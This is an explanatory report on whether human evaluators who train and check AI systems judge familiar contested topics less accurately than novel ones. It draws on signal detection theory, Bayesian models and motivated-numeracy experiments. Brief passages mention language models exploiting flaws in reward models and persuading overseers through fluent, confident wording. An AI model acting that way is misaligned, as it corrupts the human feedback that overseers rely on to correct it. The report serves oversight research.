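# Are human evaluators less reliable on familiar contested topics than on new ones?

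## What is being compared, and how an evaluator's reliability is measured

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots rely partly on people to train and check them. A human evaluator reads what a system has produced and decides whether it is true, good, or better than an alternative. Evaluators are called "judges" in experiments where AI systems argue before a person, and usually "annotators" in data-labelling projects.

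Most evaluators have heard the arguments about vaccines or gun control many times and have taken a side. On a new question, they have less of an opinion to defend but also less knowledge to draw on. It is therefore unclear whether they judge familiar disputes more or less reliably than new questions.

The answer affects how far people can be trusted to check the work of AI systems as it extends to unfamiliar subjects. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect AI agents to take over more and more of the research into whether AI systems are safe. People would still review the results, but the agents' assessments would increasingly involve concepts that the reviewers do not know. This change might do little harm if evaluators' errors come mainly from prior belief (what they thought before seeing the evidence), but it could do a great deal if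 evaluators depend on background knowledge.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates it with a case from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

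Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. A widely used rule for the fitting is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance that an annotator picks A, and a one-point lead for A raises that chance to 73%. Fitting the model finds the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model.

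That equation has no term for truth. Preference and truth coincided in the South African case, but if most annotators share a mistaken leaning, the scores will reflect it too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors first among the sources of systematic error in human ratings, ahead of limited attention and cognitive biases. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage of the process, from choosing training data to overseeing a deployed system. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, including "plural and contested values" and "expertise-limited verification", which correspond to the contested and new questions compared here.

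Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people could not judge unaided. AISI describes the general idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. An AI assistant might help the evaluator, or two AI systems might argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, which is called debate. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. All of these methods still need an evaluator. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a method splits a hard question into parts, some parts will still call for judgement, and experts may disagree about them.

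### Familiar, contested and checkable

Three properties of a topic are easy to confuse. A topic is familiar to an evaluator who has encountered it many times, novel to one who has never encountered it, and unprecedented if nobody has. It is contested if the public has split into known camps over it. It is checkable if somebody can find out whether a given answer is right.

Gun control is familiar and contested, and only partly checkable. Researchers can count gun deaths, but it is harder to show how a particular law affected that number, and counting deaths can't settle what the law ought to be. Whether vinegar removes limescale is just as familiar to many people, but it isn't contested, and anyone with limescale in their kettle can test it.

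A new research result can be unprecedented, uncontested and checkable. A specialist can check a new mathematical proof line by line, for example. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. They call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria, and hard to supervise if it is fuzzy and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. One piece of research may involve both crisp and fuzzy tasks, since checking a proof is crisp but judging what it implies for the rest of the field may be very hard.

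Mirror life is a harder case. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and cells use one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that scientists fear mirror bacteria could escape immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators. Nobody can test this claim directly, because nobody has made a mirror organism and experts estimate that it would take another 10 to 30 years. Scientists first gave the warning in 1992, so the question is not strictly new, but it is new to most people who encounter it.

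Mirror life is also already in dispute. Specialists largely agree that nobody should build a mirror organism, but it is harder to decide which related research to allow, because mirror versions of single molecules may make useful drugs. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pushing to ban or heavily restrict research of this kind. So a question can attract opposing policies before most of the public has heard of it, and an evaluator who is new to it may still take a side based on an older argument, such as the one over genetically modified crops.

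All this makes clean comparisons difficult. Someone who did worse on gun control than on a new proof might have been misled by their politics, or the evidence on gun control might be less clear. An experimenter also needs to know the answer to mark an evaluator right or wrong, so most "new" questions in experiments are new only to the participant. Bowkis and colleagues propose using such questions as substitutes for truly new ones in future studies, for example by giving non-experts tasks that an expert can mark. This is sensible, but performance on these tasks may not carry over to questions that no expert can yet answer.

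### Two ways of being wrong

In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, report that researchers later traced part of the problem to differences in caution. Some radiologists needed less evidence than others to report disease, regardless of their skill at reading the image.

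Signal detection theory separates discrimination, which is how well an evaluator tells true claims from false ones, from response bias, which is a leaning towards one verdict regardless of the evidence. The theory assumes that each claim gives the evaluator an impression of how true it is. True claims seem truer on average, but impressions vary, so those of true claims and those of false claims form overlapping bell curves. The evaluator accepts any claim whose impression passes a threshold.

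Two numbers then describe the evaluator. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination: it is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation (their typical spread). At zero the evaluator cannot tell true from false at all. The second, c, measures response bias: it is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the averages, in the same units. A positive c means a leaning towards "false" and a negative c a leaning towards "true". From these follow the rates of correct verdicts:

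share of true claims accepted = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false claims rejected = Φ(d′/2 + c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.5) is about 93%. Raising d′ improves both rates, while raising c improves the second but worsens the first.

Suppose one judge knows a contested topic well, with a d′ of 1.5, but demands more evidence for claims that hurt their own side (c = 0.75) and less for claims that help it (c = −0.75). A second judge is new to a different topic, with a d′ of 0.8 and no leaning (c = 0). The figures are invented, and half the claims in each row are true.

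| Claims being judged | d′ | c | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested topic, against the judge's side | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 93% | 72% |
| Contested topic, for the judge's side | 1.5 | −0.75 | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| Novel topic | 0.8 | 0 | 66% | 66% | 66% |

On average, the judge of the contested topic is right more often than the newcomer, 72% of the time compared with 66%. But when a true claim goes against their side, that judge accepts it only about half the time, while the newcomer accepts about two true claims in three. The first judge's lead also depends on the mix of true and false claims. If more than about 64% of the claims against that judge's side were true, the newcomer would get more of those claims right. Which judge is more reliable therefore depends on what one measures and which mistakes matter most.

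The model assumes that the two curves have the same spread, which Stanislaw and Todorov consider particularly suspect for some tasks. Testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than plain true-or-false verdicts. Where it fails, d′ shifts along with response bias, so the model no longer cleanly separates sensitivity from bias. Still, d′ improves on the percentage of correct answers, which mixes the two even when the assumption holds.

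In studies of political news and statements, whether a claim suits people's politics affects how readily they believe it more than how well they tell true from false. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 true-or-false judgements of news headlines. Participants were right about 68% of the time. They were more likely to call a headline true when it suited their politics (an effect of 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.37), but their ability to tell true from false showed no credible change (0.10, from −0.01 to 0.20). *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a separate experiment on politicians' statements, did find that people were better at telling true from false when the statements suited their politics, but this effect (about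 0.08) was far smaller than the effect on belief (about 0.66).

These results compare congenial with uncongenial items, which is narrower than comparing contested topics with new ones. Familiarity also has a narrower meaning here. It refers to recognising a particular headline, which someone who knows the gun control debate thoroughly may never have seen. In the six experiments that measured this recognition, Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more inclined to believe headlines they recognised, but found no credible change in their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

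### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so measuring it requires a known right answer. When there isn't one, researchers often report consistency instead, which is whether the same evaluator gives the same verdict on the same item twice. High consistency doesn't rule out prejudice, since a prejudiced evaluator can give the same verdict both times.

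Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give an item the same label. It is easy to compute and easily mistaken for accuracy. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise risky situations, three people labelled each of 243 samples. They agreed on about 77%, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74 (a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The paper reports these figures under the heading "human reliability", although they don't measure whether the labels were right. Agreement is also substituted for accuracy when AI systems grade other AI systems. *PromptOps* (2026) defines such a grader's "human alignment" as its agreement with human judgements on the task, which is best compared with how much the humans agree with one another.

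Evaluators who agree less often can still be more accurate, as the invented judges illustrate. Two people with the contested-topic judge's discrimination and strength of leaning, whose mistakes are otherwise unrelated, will agree on about 69% of claims if they belong to the same camp and 50% if they belong to opposite camps. Each is 72% accurate in either case. Two newcomers to the novel topic will agree on about 55%, more often than the opposed pair, although each newcomer is right less often. Agreement on a contested topic may therefore be low because people who discriminate well lean in opposite directions, or high because they lean the same way.

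Calibration is how closely evaluators' confidence matches how often they are right. Well-calibrated people who say they are 90% sure are right nine times in ten. Calibration can vary separately from discrimination. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Democrats told true headlines from false ones better than Republicans did, but had no better insight into when their own answers were right. AISI raises the possibility of giving more weight to confident raters and less to badly calibrated ones. Weighting by confidence alone would backfire on any topic where strong opinions make people sure of wrong answers.

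Many studies of contested topics measure none of these quantities. They ask people to rate the strength of arguments for and against something like the death penalty, and find that people give higher ratings to arguments for their own side. This gap, called prior-belief bias, doesn't show who is mistaken, because nobody has established how strong the arguments are, and one side's arguments may be better. A smaller gap on unfamiliar topics would be evidence that people judge new questions more evenly, but it wouldn't show whether they also judge them more correctly.

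## Why prior beliefs change how evidence is judged

The best-known demonstration of prior-belief bias is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers recruited 48 Stanford students, half firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student saw two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. After reading about each study's method, along with some criticisms and replies, the students rated how convincing it was on a scale from −8 to 8. They tended to give the study that supported their own view a higher rating. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found much the same pattern.

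| Average rating of how convincing the study was | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the death penalty deters | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Lord and colleagues proposed that people take welcome evidence at face value and examine unwelcome evidence critically. Consistent with this, the original data showed that students on both sides moved slightly in the direction of a study's result when they had seen only the result. Their views diverged after they read about the method and the criticisms, which gave them grounds for objecting.

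The students also reported that the two studies together had strengthened their original views, but this claim has held up less well than the finding about their ratings. Everyone in the experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixtures, both camps moved the way the evidence pointed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarisation occurs after mixed evidence, but infrequently. The finding about ratings is also more relevant to AI training, because annotators supply ratings.

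### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome arguments

Edwards and Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), turned the 1979 proposal into a step-by-step model. In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own opinion. The reader searches memory for ways to undermine the argument only if it clashes with that opinion, and whatever turns up counts against the argument.

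Two rival accounts predict the same ratings for different reasons. People may have stored more material that favours their own side, so any argument on the topic brings it to mind. Or they may search their memory for support for the conclusion they prefer, as Kunda (1990) proposed. Edwards and Smith reasoned that, on either account, welcome and unwelcome arguments should bring the same number of thoughts to mind.

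Their first experiment used 54 undergraduates who had stated their opinions four to six weeks earlier. Each read 14 arguments, one for each side of seven issues, each with a single premise and a conclusion. One argument was that governments should abolish the death penalty because it might kill innocent people. Students were asked to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true. On five of the seven issues, they rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with. When they later had three minutes to list their thoughts about a conclusion, those who disliked it listed mostly objections.

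In the second experiment, 85 students with middling knowledge of the death penalty read one argument against it. Those who disagreed with the argument listed 5.2 thoughts on average, and those who agreed listed 3.5. The people with the strongest feelings raised the most objections to the unwelcome argument and were also the most likely to repeat an objection in different words.

The first experiment found no significant bias on two issues: whether courts may sentence murderers under 16 to death, and whether police may check drivers' blood alcohol at random. These results are the most relevant to new topics, because Edwards and Smith suggest that students were less familiar with both issues. That would fit their model, since people with few objections in memory would find few to raise. But the evidence that students were less familiar is weak. They rated their knowledge of both issues at 2.48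 on a four-point scale, and their knowledge of adoption by gay couples, where the bias was large, at 2.50. They also rated the arguments in favour on the first two issues as the weakest of all fourteen, which may have left less room for bias to show.

If the model is right, evaluators are unbiased on a new topic because they don't scrutinize either side's arguments. With no objections already in memory, they accept every argument more or less at face value, which is fair to both sides but doesn't help them catch bad arguments.

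People can also prefer one answer to a question that is new to them. Kunda defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, so motivated reasoning doesn't require a prior opinion. Edwards and Smith describe one of Kunda's experiments, in which people read an argument linking caffeine to a disease that supposedly affects only women. Women found the argument weaker than men did, although the topic was presumably new to both. In a similar experiment by Ditto and Lopez, some people took a bogus saliva test and were told that they lacked an enzyme. They rated the test as less accurate than people with good results did, and waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding that it had finished.

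### When distrust is reasonable

The readers may still have reasoned well. Someone whose living-room thermometer shows 60°C should conclude that the thermometer is broken. Hahn and Harris (2014) apply the same reasoning to experiments on prior belief in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*. Participants read someone's report of the evidence rather than observing it themselves, so a report that contradicts a well-founded belief gives them reason to doubt its source.

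Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give a formal version with three parts: a claim H, a report about it, and the reliability of the source. The chance of hearing a given report if H is true is

P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

and the same formula with "not H" gives the chance of hearing it if H is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds on H by the ratio of these two chances.

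Suppose a source is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin flip, and it reports that claim H is false. If H is true, an always-right source would never report this and a coin-flipping source would report it half the time, so the probability of the report is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If H is false, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The report is three times as likely if H is false, so every judge should divide their odds on H by three.

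| Belief in H before | Belief in H after | Trust in the source before | Trust in the source after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

All three judges follow the same rule and start with the same trust in the source, yet the judge who believed H now thinks the source is probably a coin-flipper, and the judge who doubted H thinks it is probably reliable. This is the same rating gap found in 1979, but here no judge wanted a particular answer. The undecided judge, who is like a newcomer to the topic, changes their belief about H the most but learns nothing about the source, because a reliable source and a coin-flipper were equally likely to say "false". Newcomers therefore have no partisan reason to distrust a source, but they also can't tell from what it says that it is unreliable.

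People seem to combine content and source in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 British sixth-form students short dialogues on questions such as whether a new drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and the difference was larger when the source was good, as the formula implies. Hahn and colleagues did not test whether a surprising message lowers trust in its source, which is the step that matters here.

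A judge who starts at 0.9 needs three independent reports against H to fall to 0.25, while an undecided judge needs only one. Even if the reasoning is sound, this caution protects the confident judge from being misled if H is true but delays the correction if H is false. When one camp on a contested topic starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, one of them is badly wrong before reading any evidence. Edwards and Smith accept that it can be rational to look harder for flaws in an argument whose conclusion seems improbable, but only if people reached their prior beliefs sensibly. They doubt that people do so on subjects such as abortion. Hahn and Harris are more optimistic, citing a simulation by Olsson in which Bayesian agents learned both from the world and from one another, adjusting their trust as they went. Some agents ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed, but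 the majority converged on the truth.

Even polarisation can follow from Bayes' rule. In a model from Jern, Chang and Kemp's *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Alice puts the probability that the death penalty deters murder at 0.8 and thinks most experts disagree with her. Bob puts it at 0.2 and also thinks most experts disagree with him. Both assume that studies are informative if the expert consensus is correct and no better than coin flips if it isn't. After two conflicting studies, Alice's probability rises to 0.88 and Bob's falls to 0.12, because each explains the unwelcome study by supposing that the experts are wrong. These assumptions are an odd combination, since each side has to believe that its view is the minority one among experts. Jern and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out such explanations. They also concede that their models don't explain why,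 in some later experiments, only people with strong prior beliefs diverged.

### What would show a distortion

Differences in how evaluators rate sources can't show whether their distrust is unreasonable. Suppose the judge whose belief in H is 0.9 hears from two independent sources of the kind just described, one saying that H is true and the other that it is false. The two reports cancel out, so the judge's belief stays at exactly 0.9, but trust in the source that agreed with the judge is now 0.60 and trust in the other is 0.07. An experimenter who collected only ratings of the sources would see what looks like a large bias, even though the judge had applied Bayes' rule correctly.

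In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, Bardolph and Coulson (2017) had 124 students read arguments on subjects such as assisted suicide and school uniforms. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Even so, on average, those who read only arguments in favour became more favourable, those who read only arguments against became less favourable, and those who read a mixture did not change their views.

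Researchers could get better evidence of distortion by measuring people's beliefs and their trust in the source beforehand, calculating how much each should change, and comparing that with how much each does change. If the judge with a prior of 0.9 ends up with a trust of 0.05 after one contrary report, when the calculation gives 0.17, the prior has lowered that trust too much. Hahn and Harris object that experiments on motivated reasoning typically show only that people respond differently in different conditions, which is a much weaker result.

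Another sign that an evaluator is departing from standard Bayesian reasoning is a change in belief that they could have predicted. The judge at 0.9 has a 70% chance of hearing "true" and rising to 0.96, and a 30% chance of hearing "false" and falling to 0.75. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 0.9, the starting point. Standard Bayesian reasoning always has this property, called the martingale property. People who can predict that a year of reading about gun control will leave them more convinced of what they already think are violating it. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that differences in background beliefs or trust cannot justify such predictable shifts within the standard framework. If so, models like that of Jern and colleagues cannot justify them either. Dorst concludes that predictable polarisation can be rational and that the standard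 assumptions must be abandoned.

Some of what Edwards and Smith observed is hard to defend on any theory, such as participants listing the same objection more than once, which adds nothing to the case against an argument. Participants also read one-sentence arguments with no source to distrust, and were told to judge only whether the conclusion followed. The source-trust defence therefore fits the invented studies of 1979 much better than it fits this experiment.

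The strictest standard for judging bias is accuracy. Hahn and Harris would call people biased in an interesting sense only if they err systematically across a wide range of cases and some other procedure would do better. The best tests of this give evaluators all the evidence, so they don't have to trust anyone. Studies of motivated numeracy, in which people read the same table of numbers with political or neutral labels, come close to doing this.

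### Does knowledge protect or arm?

Evaluators usually know more about familiar topics, and that knowledge could make their judgments better or worse. Someone who knows the murder rates of several states can notice that a study has used only the states that support its conclusion, while someone without such facts can only go by how the study sounds. In signal detection terms, knowledge would then raise discrimination. But on the disconfirmation model, people who know more are also more likely to find objections when they look for them. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge have argued that politically sophisticated people are more biased for this reason. If so, knowledge would strengthen response bias.

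Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, tested for both effects and found neither. They gave 141 students arguments about animal testing or the death penalty, along with factual quizzes on both topics and on politics. Students again favoured arguments for their own side, but neither topic knowledge nor political knowledge predicted how strongly. Students on one campus differ little in knowledge, and the topic quizzes had only eight questions each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

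Training may make evaluators both better at telling strong evidence from weak and more biased by their prior beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) asked psychologists and undergraduates to evaluate hypothetical findings. Beliefs about the hypothesis swayed the psychologists more than the undergraduates. Everyone could spot weak correlational results, but only graduate students and faculty could spot weak experimental ones. These results fit the idea that training has both effects, though the source is a conference poster that gives little detail.

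The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that the bias depends on the particular conviction rather than the person. On his view, intelligence does little to prevent it, and someone's bias on one issue is a poor predictor of their bias on another. The first experiment by Edwards and Smith offers limited support for this, since the same group of students was strongly biased about corporal punishment but not detectably biased about roadside alcohol checks. If Stanovich is right, a company can't solve the problem by screening for unbiased annotators and would have to match annotators to topics on which they have no strong convictions. Novelty itself also wouldn't protect against bias. A familiar topic that nobody cares about should be as safe as a new one, and a new topic should stop being safe once people form convictions about it.

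### What stands in for a prior on a new topic

An evaluator who has never thought about a question rarely stays evenly undecided for long. Without an opinion of their own, they may rely on a group's values. Cohen (2003), in *Party over policy*, notes that people who don't know where their group stands can estimate what someone with their values ought to think. For example, a political partisan might infer from an unfamiliar welfare programme's features whether it is liberal or conservative. The resulting bias could look just like bias on a familiar topic, even though the evaluator has only just formed an opinion.

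People can also judge a new topic by analogy with a familiar one. A reader new to mirror life, for example, may fall back on a view about genetically modified crops. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read trace many biases to a tendency to make beliefs fit together. This tendency usually serves people well, but it leads to errors when one of the connected beliefs is mistaken or carries too much weight. Their examples include the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. An attitude to genetically modified crops could spread to mirror bacteria in the same way.

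First impressions can persist even on subjects in which people have no stake. In a type of experiment popular in the 1960s, people saw coloured chips drawn from a bag and judged whether the bag was, say, 60% red and 40% blue or the reverse. A red chip should raise the probability that the bag is mostly red from 0.5 to 0.6, and a blue chip should then return it to 0.5. Hahn and Harris report that after conflicting sequences that should have cancelled out, people's judgements did not always return fully to the starting point. They take this as evidence against motivational explanations, since it is hard to imagine a belief in which people have less invested. On new topics, whichever side an evaluator hears first may therefore get an advantage unrelated to its merits.

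The remaining substitutes come from the text and its presentation. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* lists the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal and social cues among the shortcuts people commonly use to decide which arguments to trust. In Hahn and colleagues' dialogues, changing the source from an email to *Science* affected ratings more than changing the number of experiments from one to fifty. Fluent and confident wording may have a similar effect, though none of the experiments described so far varied it. This possibility matters for AI oversight because language models can write fluently and confidently about almost anything, whether or not they are right.

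### The predictions side by side

Most of these accounts predict less prior-belief bias on new topics, but they differ on whether another bias replaces it and on how accuracy changes.

| Account | Familiar contested topic | New topic | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconfirmation (Edwards and Smith) | People read unwelcome arguments for longer, raise more objections and give lower ratings | A small gap between the sides, and little scrutiny of either | An equally large gap among people with no opinion and no stored objections |
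| Motivated reasoning (Kunda) | Bias wherever the evaluator wants a particular answer | Bias if the answer has a personal cost, otherwise little | No bias even when a new finding threatens the evaluator |
| Source trust (Hahn and Harris) | Low trust in sources that contradict a firm belief, but beliefs still move with the evidence | Equal trust in both sides and large changes of mind | Bias that persists when evaluators can check everything themselves |
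| Knowledge protects | Good discrimination | Poor discrimination, with mistakes in both directions | Informed people no better at telling true claims from false ones |
| Knowledge arms | The best-informed partisans are the most biased | Little bias, since people have few counterarguments | Bias that stays level or falls as knowledge rises |
| Bias attaches to convictions (Stanovich) | Bias varies from issue to issue within the same person | Little bias until a conviction forms | People biased on one issue turn out to be biased on most others |
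| Substitutes for a prior | They add little to an existing opinion | Ratings follow group values, analogies, the first report heard or the style of the text | Ratings of new claims unrelated to any of these |

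## Laboratory tasks given with contested and with neutral content

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether a contested topic lowers accuracy by giving 1,111 American adults the same problem and changing only its subject. Participants saw a small table of invented results. Some read that it came from a trial of a new skin cream, and others read that it showed what happened to crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Everyone then chose which of two conclusions the numbers supported, so there was a right answer, and nobody had to decide whether to trust the source.

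### One table, two subjects

This is one version of the skin-cream table, with the correct calculation added on the right.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6% |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better, so it did harm. Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some compare 223 with 75 and notice that most users improved. Others compare 223 with 107 and notice that more users than non-users improved. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

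The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer. The gun version used the same numbers, with cities in place of patients. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully.

Only 41% of all answers were right, which is worse than guessing. The regression results in Kahan and colleagues' working paper let one calculate how often a participant with average numeracy was right in each version.

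| Correct conclusion | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|
| The cream made rashes worse | 33% |
| The cream helped | 45% |
| The gun ban raised crime | 51% |
| The gun ban lowered crime | 36% |

The two skin-cream figures average 39% and the two gun figures 44%. A typical participant was not less accurate about guns, although Kahan and colleagues describe the gun answers as less accurate. The participants with the best numeracy scores, roughly the top tenth, were less accurate about guns, with 75% right about the skin cream and 57% right about the gun ban.

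The task is an unusual measure of judgement because the shortcuts are so tempting. Participants with average numeracy said that the ban had raised crime 51% of the time when the table supported that conclusion and 64% of the time when it supported the opposite, so their discrimination, in signal detection terms, was below zero. Most people did not weigh the evidence correctly, which left little room for a contested topic to reduce their accuracy.

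### Does skill make the bias worse?

Politics clearly affected answers about the gun ban but not about the skin cream. Liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that the ban lowered crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed that the ban raised crime. Kahan and colleagues estimated that, among people who got three numeracy questions right, partisans whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than partisans whose side it undercut. Among people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between those gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

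Their explanation is that numerate people use their skill selectively. The shortcut gives everyone a quick but wrong answer, and people accept it if it suits their politics. If it doesn't, the numerate ones do the division and find the correct answer, which does suit their politics. Numeracy raised accuracy by 21 points for conservatives and 32 points for liberals when the correct answer suited them. When it did not, the gains were 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

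Later experiments mostly support the claim that political content biases answers, and not the claim that skill with numbers makes this bias worse.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) is one of the strongest tests. Kahan and a colleague had suggested that earlier replications failed because their samples did not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and five contested topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, but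 by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned in the opposite direction. Political fit made a difference of 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and 2 points among the rest, but the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Other replications found broadly similar results. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with a published analysis plan and about 3,000 people. It found no general tendency for political bias to grow with numeracy, according to Yu and Opfer (2024) in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) gave 746 people, most of them British, either the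 skin-cream problem or one about whether a stricter entry policy reduced radicalisation among immigrants. Political outlook affected answers about immigration, but no more among numerate people than among others. This is weaker evidence against the second claim, because Connor and colleagues could not afford the 1,600 participants they had planned for. They also asked everyone to research the topic for ten minutes first, which may have changed how people approached the problem.

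Attempts to reproduce the original result have had mixed outcomes. In 2020, Connor and colleagues listed four successful replications, one of them by two of the original authors. In 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The 9-point political bias in their own large sample is probably a better guide to the typical size of the bias than the 25 and 45 points in the original study.

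A bias of this kind does not necessarily lower average accuracy. If half the tables favour each side, people gain roughly as much accuracy on the tables that suit their views as they lose on the others. Testing whether contested content lowers accuracy overall requires a neutral version for comparison, which Stagnaro and colleagues did not include. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) included one in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. They gave British participants either the skin-cream problem or a problem about whether letting German towns open Muslim prayer rooms more freely affected support for Islamic extremism. Their main analysis covered people who scored especially high or low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism.

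| Participants | Contested topic | Right on skin cream | Right on contested topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues, average numeracy | Gun ban | 39% | 44% |
| Kahan and colleagues, top tenth in numeracy | Gun ban | 75% | 57% |
| Connor and colleagues, everyone | Immigration | 45% | 40% |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, main analysis | Prayer rooms | 63% | 54% |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, high numeracy | Prayer rooms | 89% | 68% |
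| Gustafsson and colleagues, low numeracy | Prayer rooms | 41% | 47% |

Neither the difference in Connor and colleagues' experiment nor the one among Gustafsson and colleagues' low-numeracy participants was statistically significant. Both large losses were among people who could usually solve the neutral problem. Gustafsson and colleagues hadn't planned to look for this pattern, but it matches the drop from 75% to 57% in the original study.

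Skilled people may lose the most accuracy on contested topics without becoming the most partisan. Gustafsson and colleagues found no evidence that numerate people were more politically biased. They suggest that anyone who already has an opinion may rely on it instead of doing the calculation. Numerate participants still did better on the prayer-room problem than less numerate participants did on either problem, so a company choosing evaluators would still want skilled people.

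### Right answers for wrong reasons

If Kahan and colleagues are right about selective effort, people who reach a correct and welcome conclusion should be able to explain it. *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) tested this in three studies with 2,799 participants, using gun-control data. People again reached the correct conclusion more often when they liked it, but they were no more likely to find a valid statistical reason for it. Numeracy and effort each made people more accurate in general, but neither affected the size of the bias.

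McKenna and Dunning call this expressive rationalisation, in which people pick the conclusion they prefer and then find a convenient reason for it. The reasons participants gave, good or bad, had some influence on their judgements of further scenarios, which suggests that they partly believed those reasons and weren't just stating their politics and ignoring the data. This account explains why numeracy doesn't increase the bias, since anyone can find a bad reason. It also means that a correct verdict on a contested topic is poor evidence that an evaluator understood the data. Someone checking evaluators' work would learn more from their reasons.

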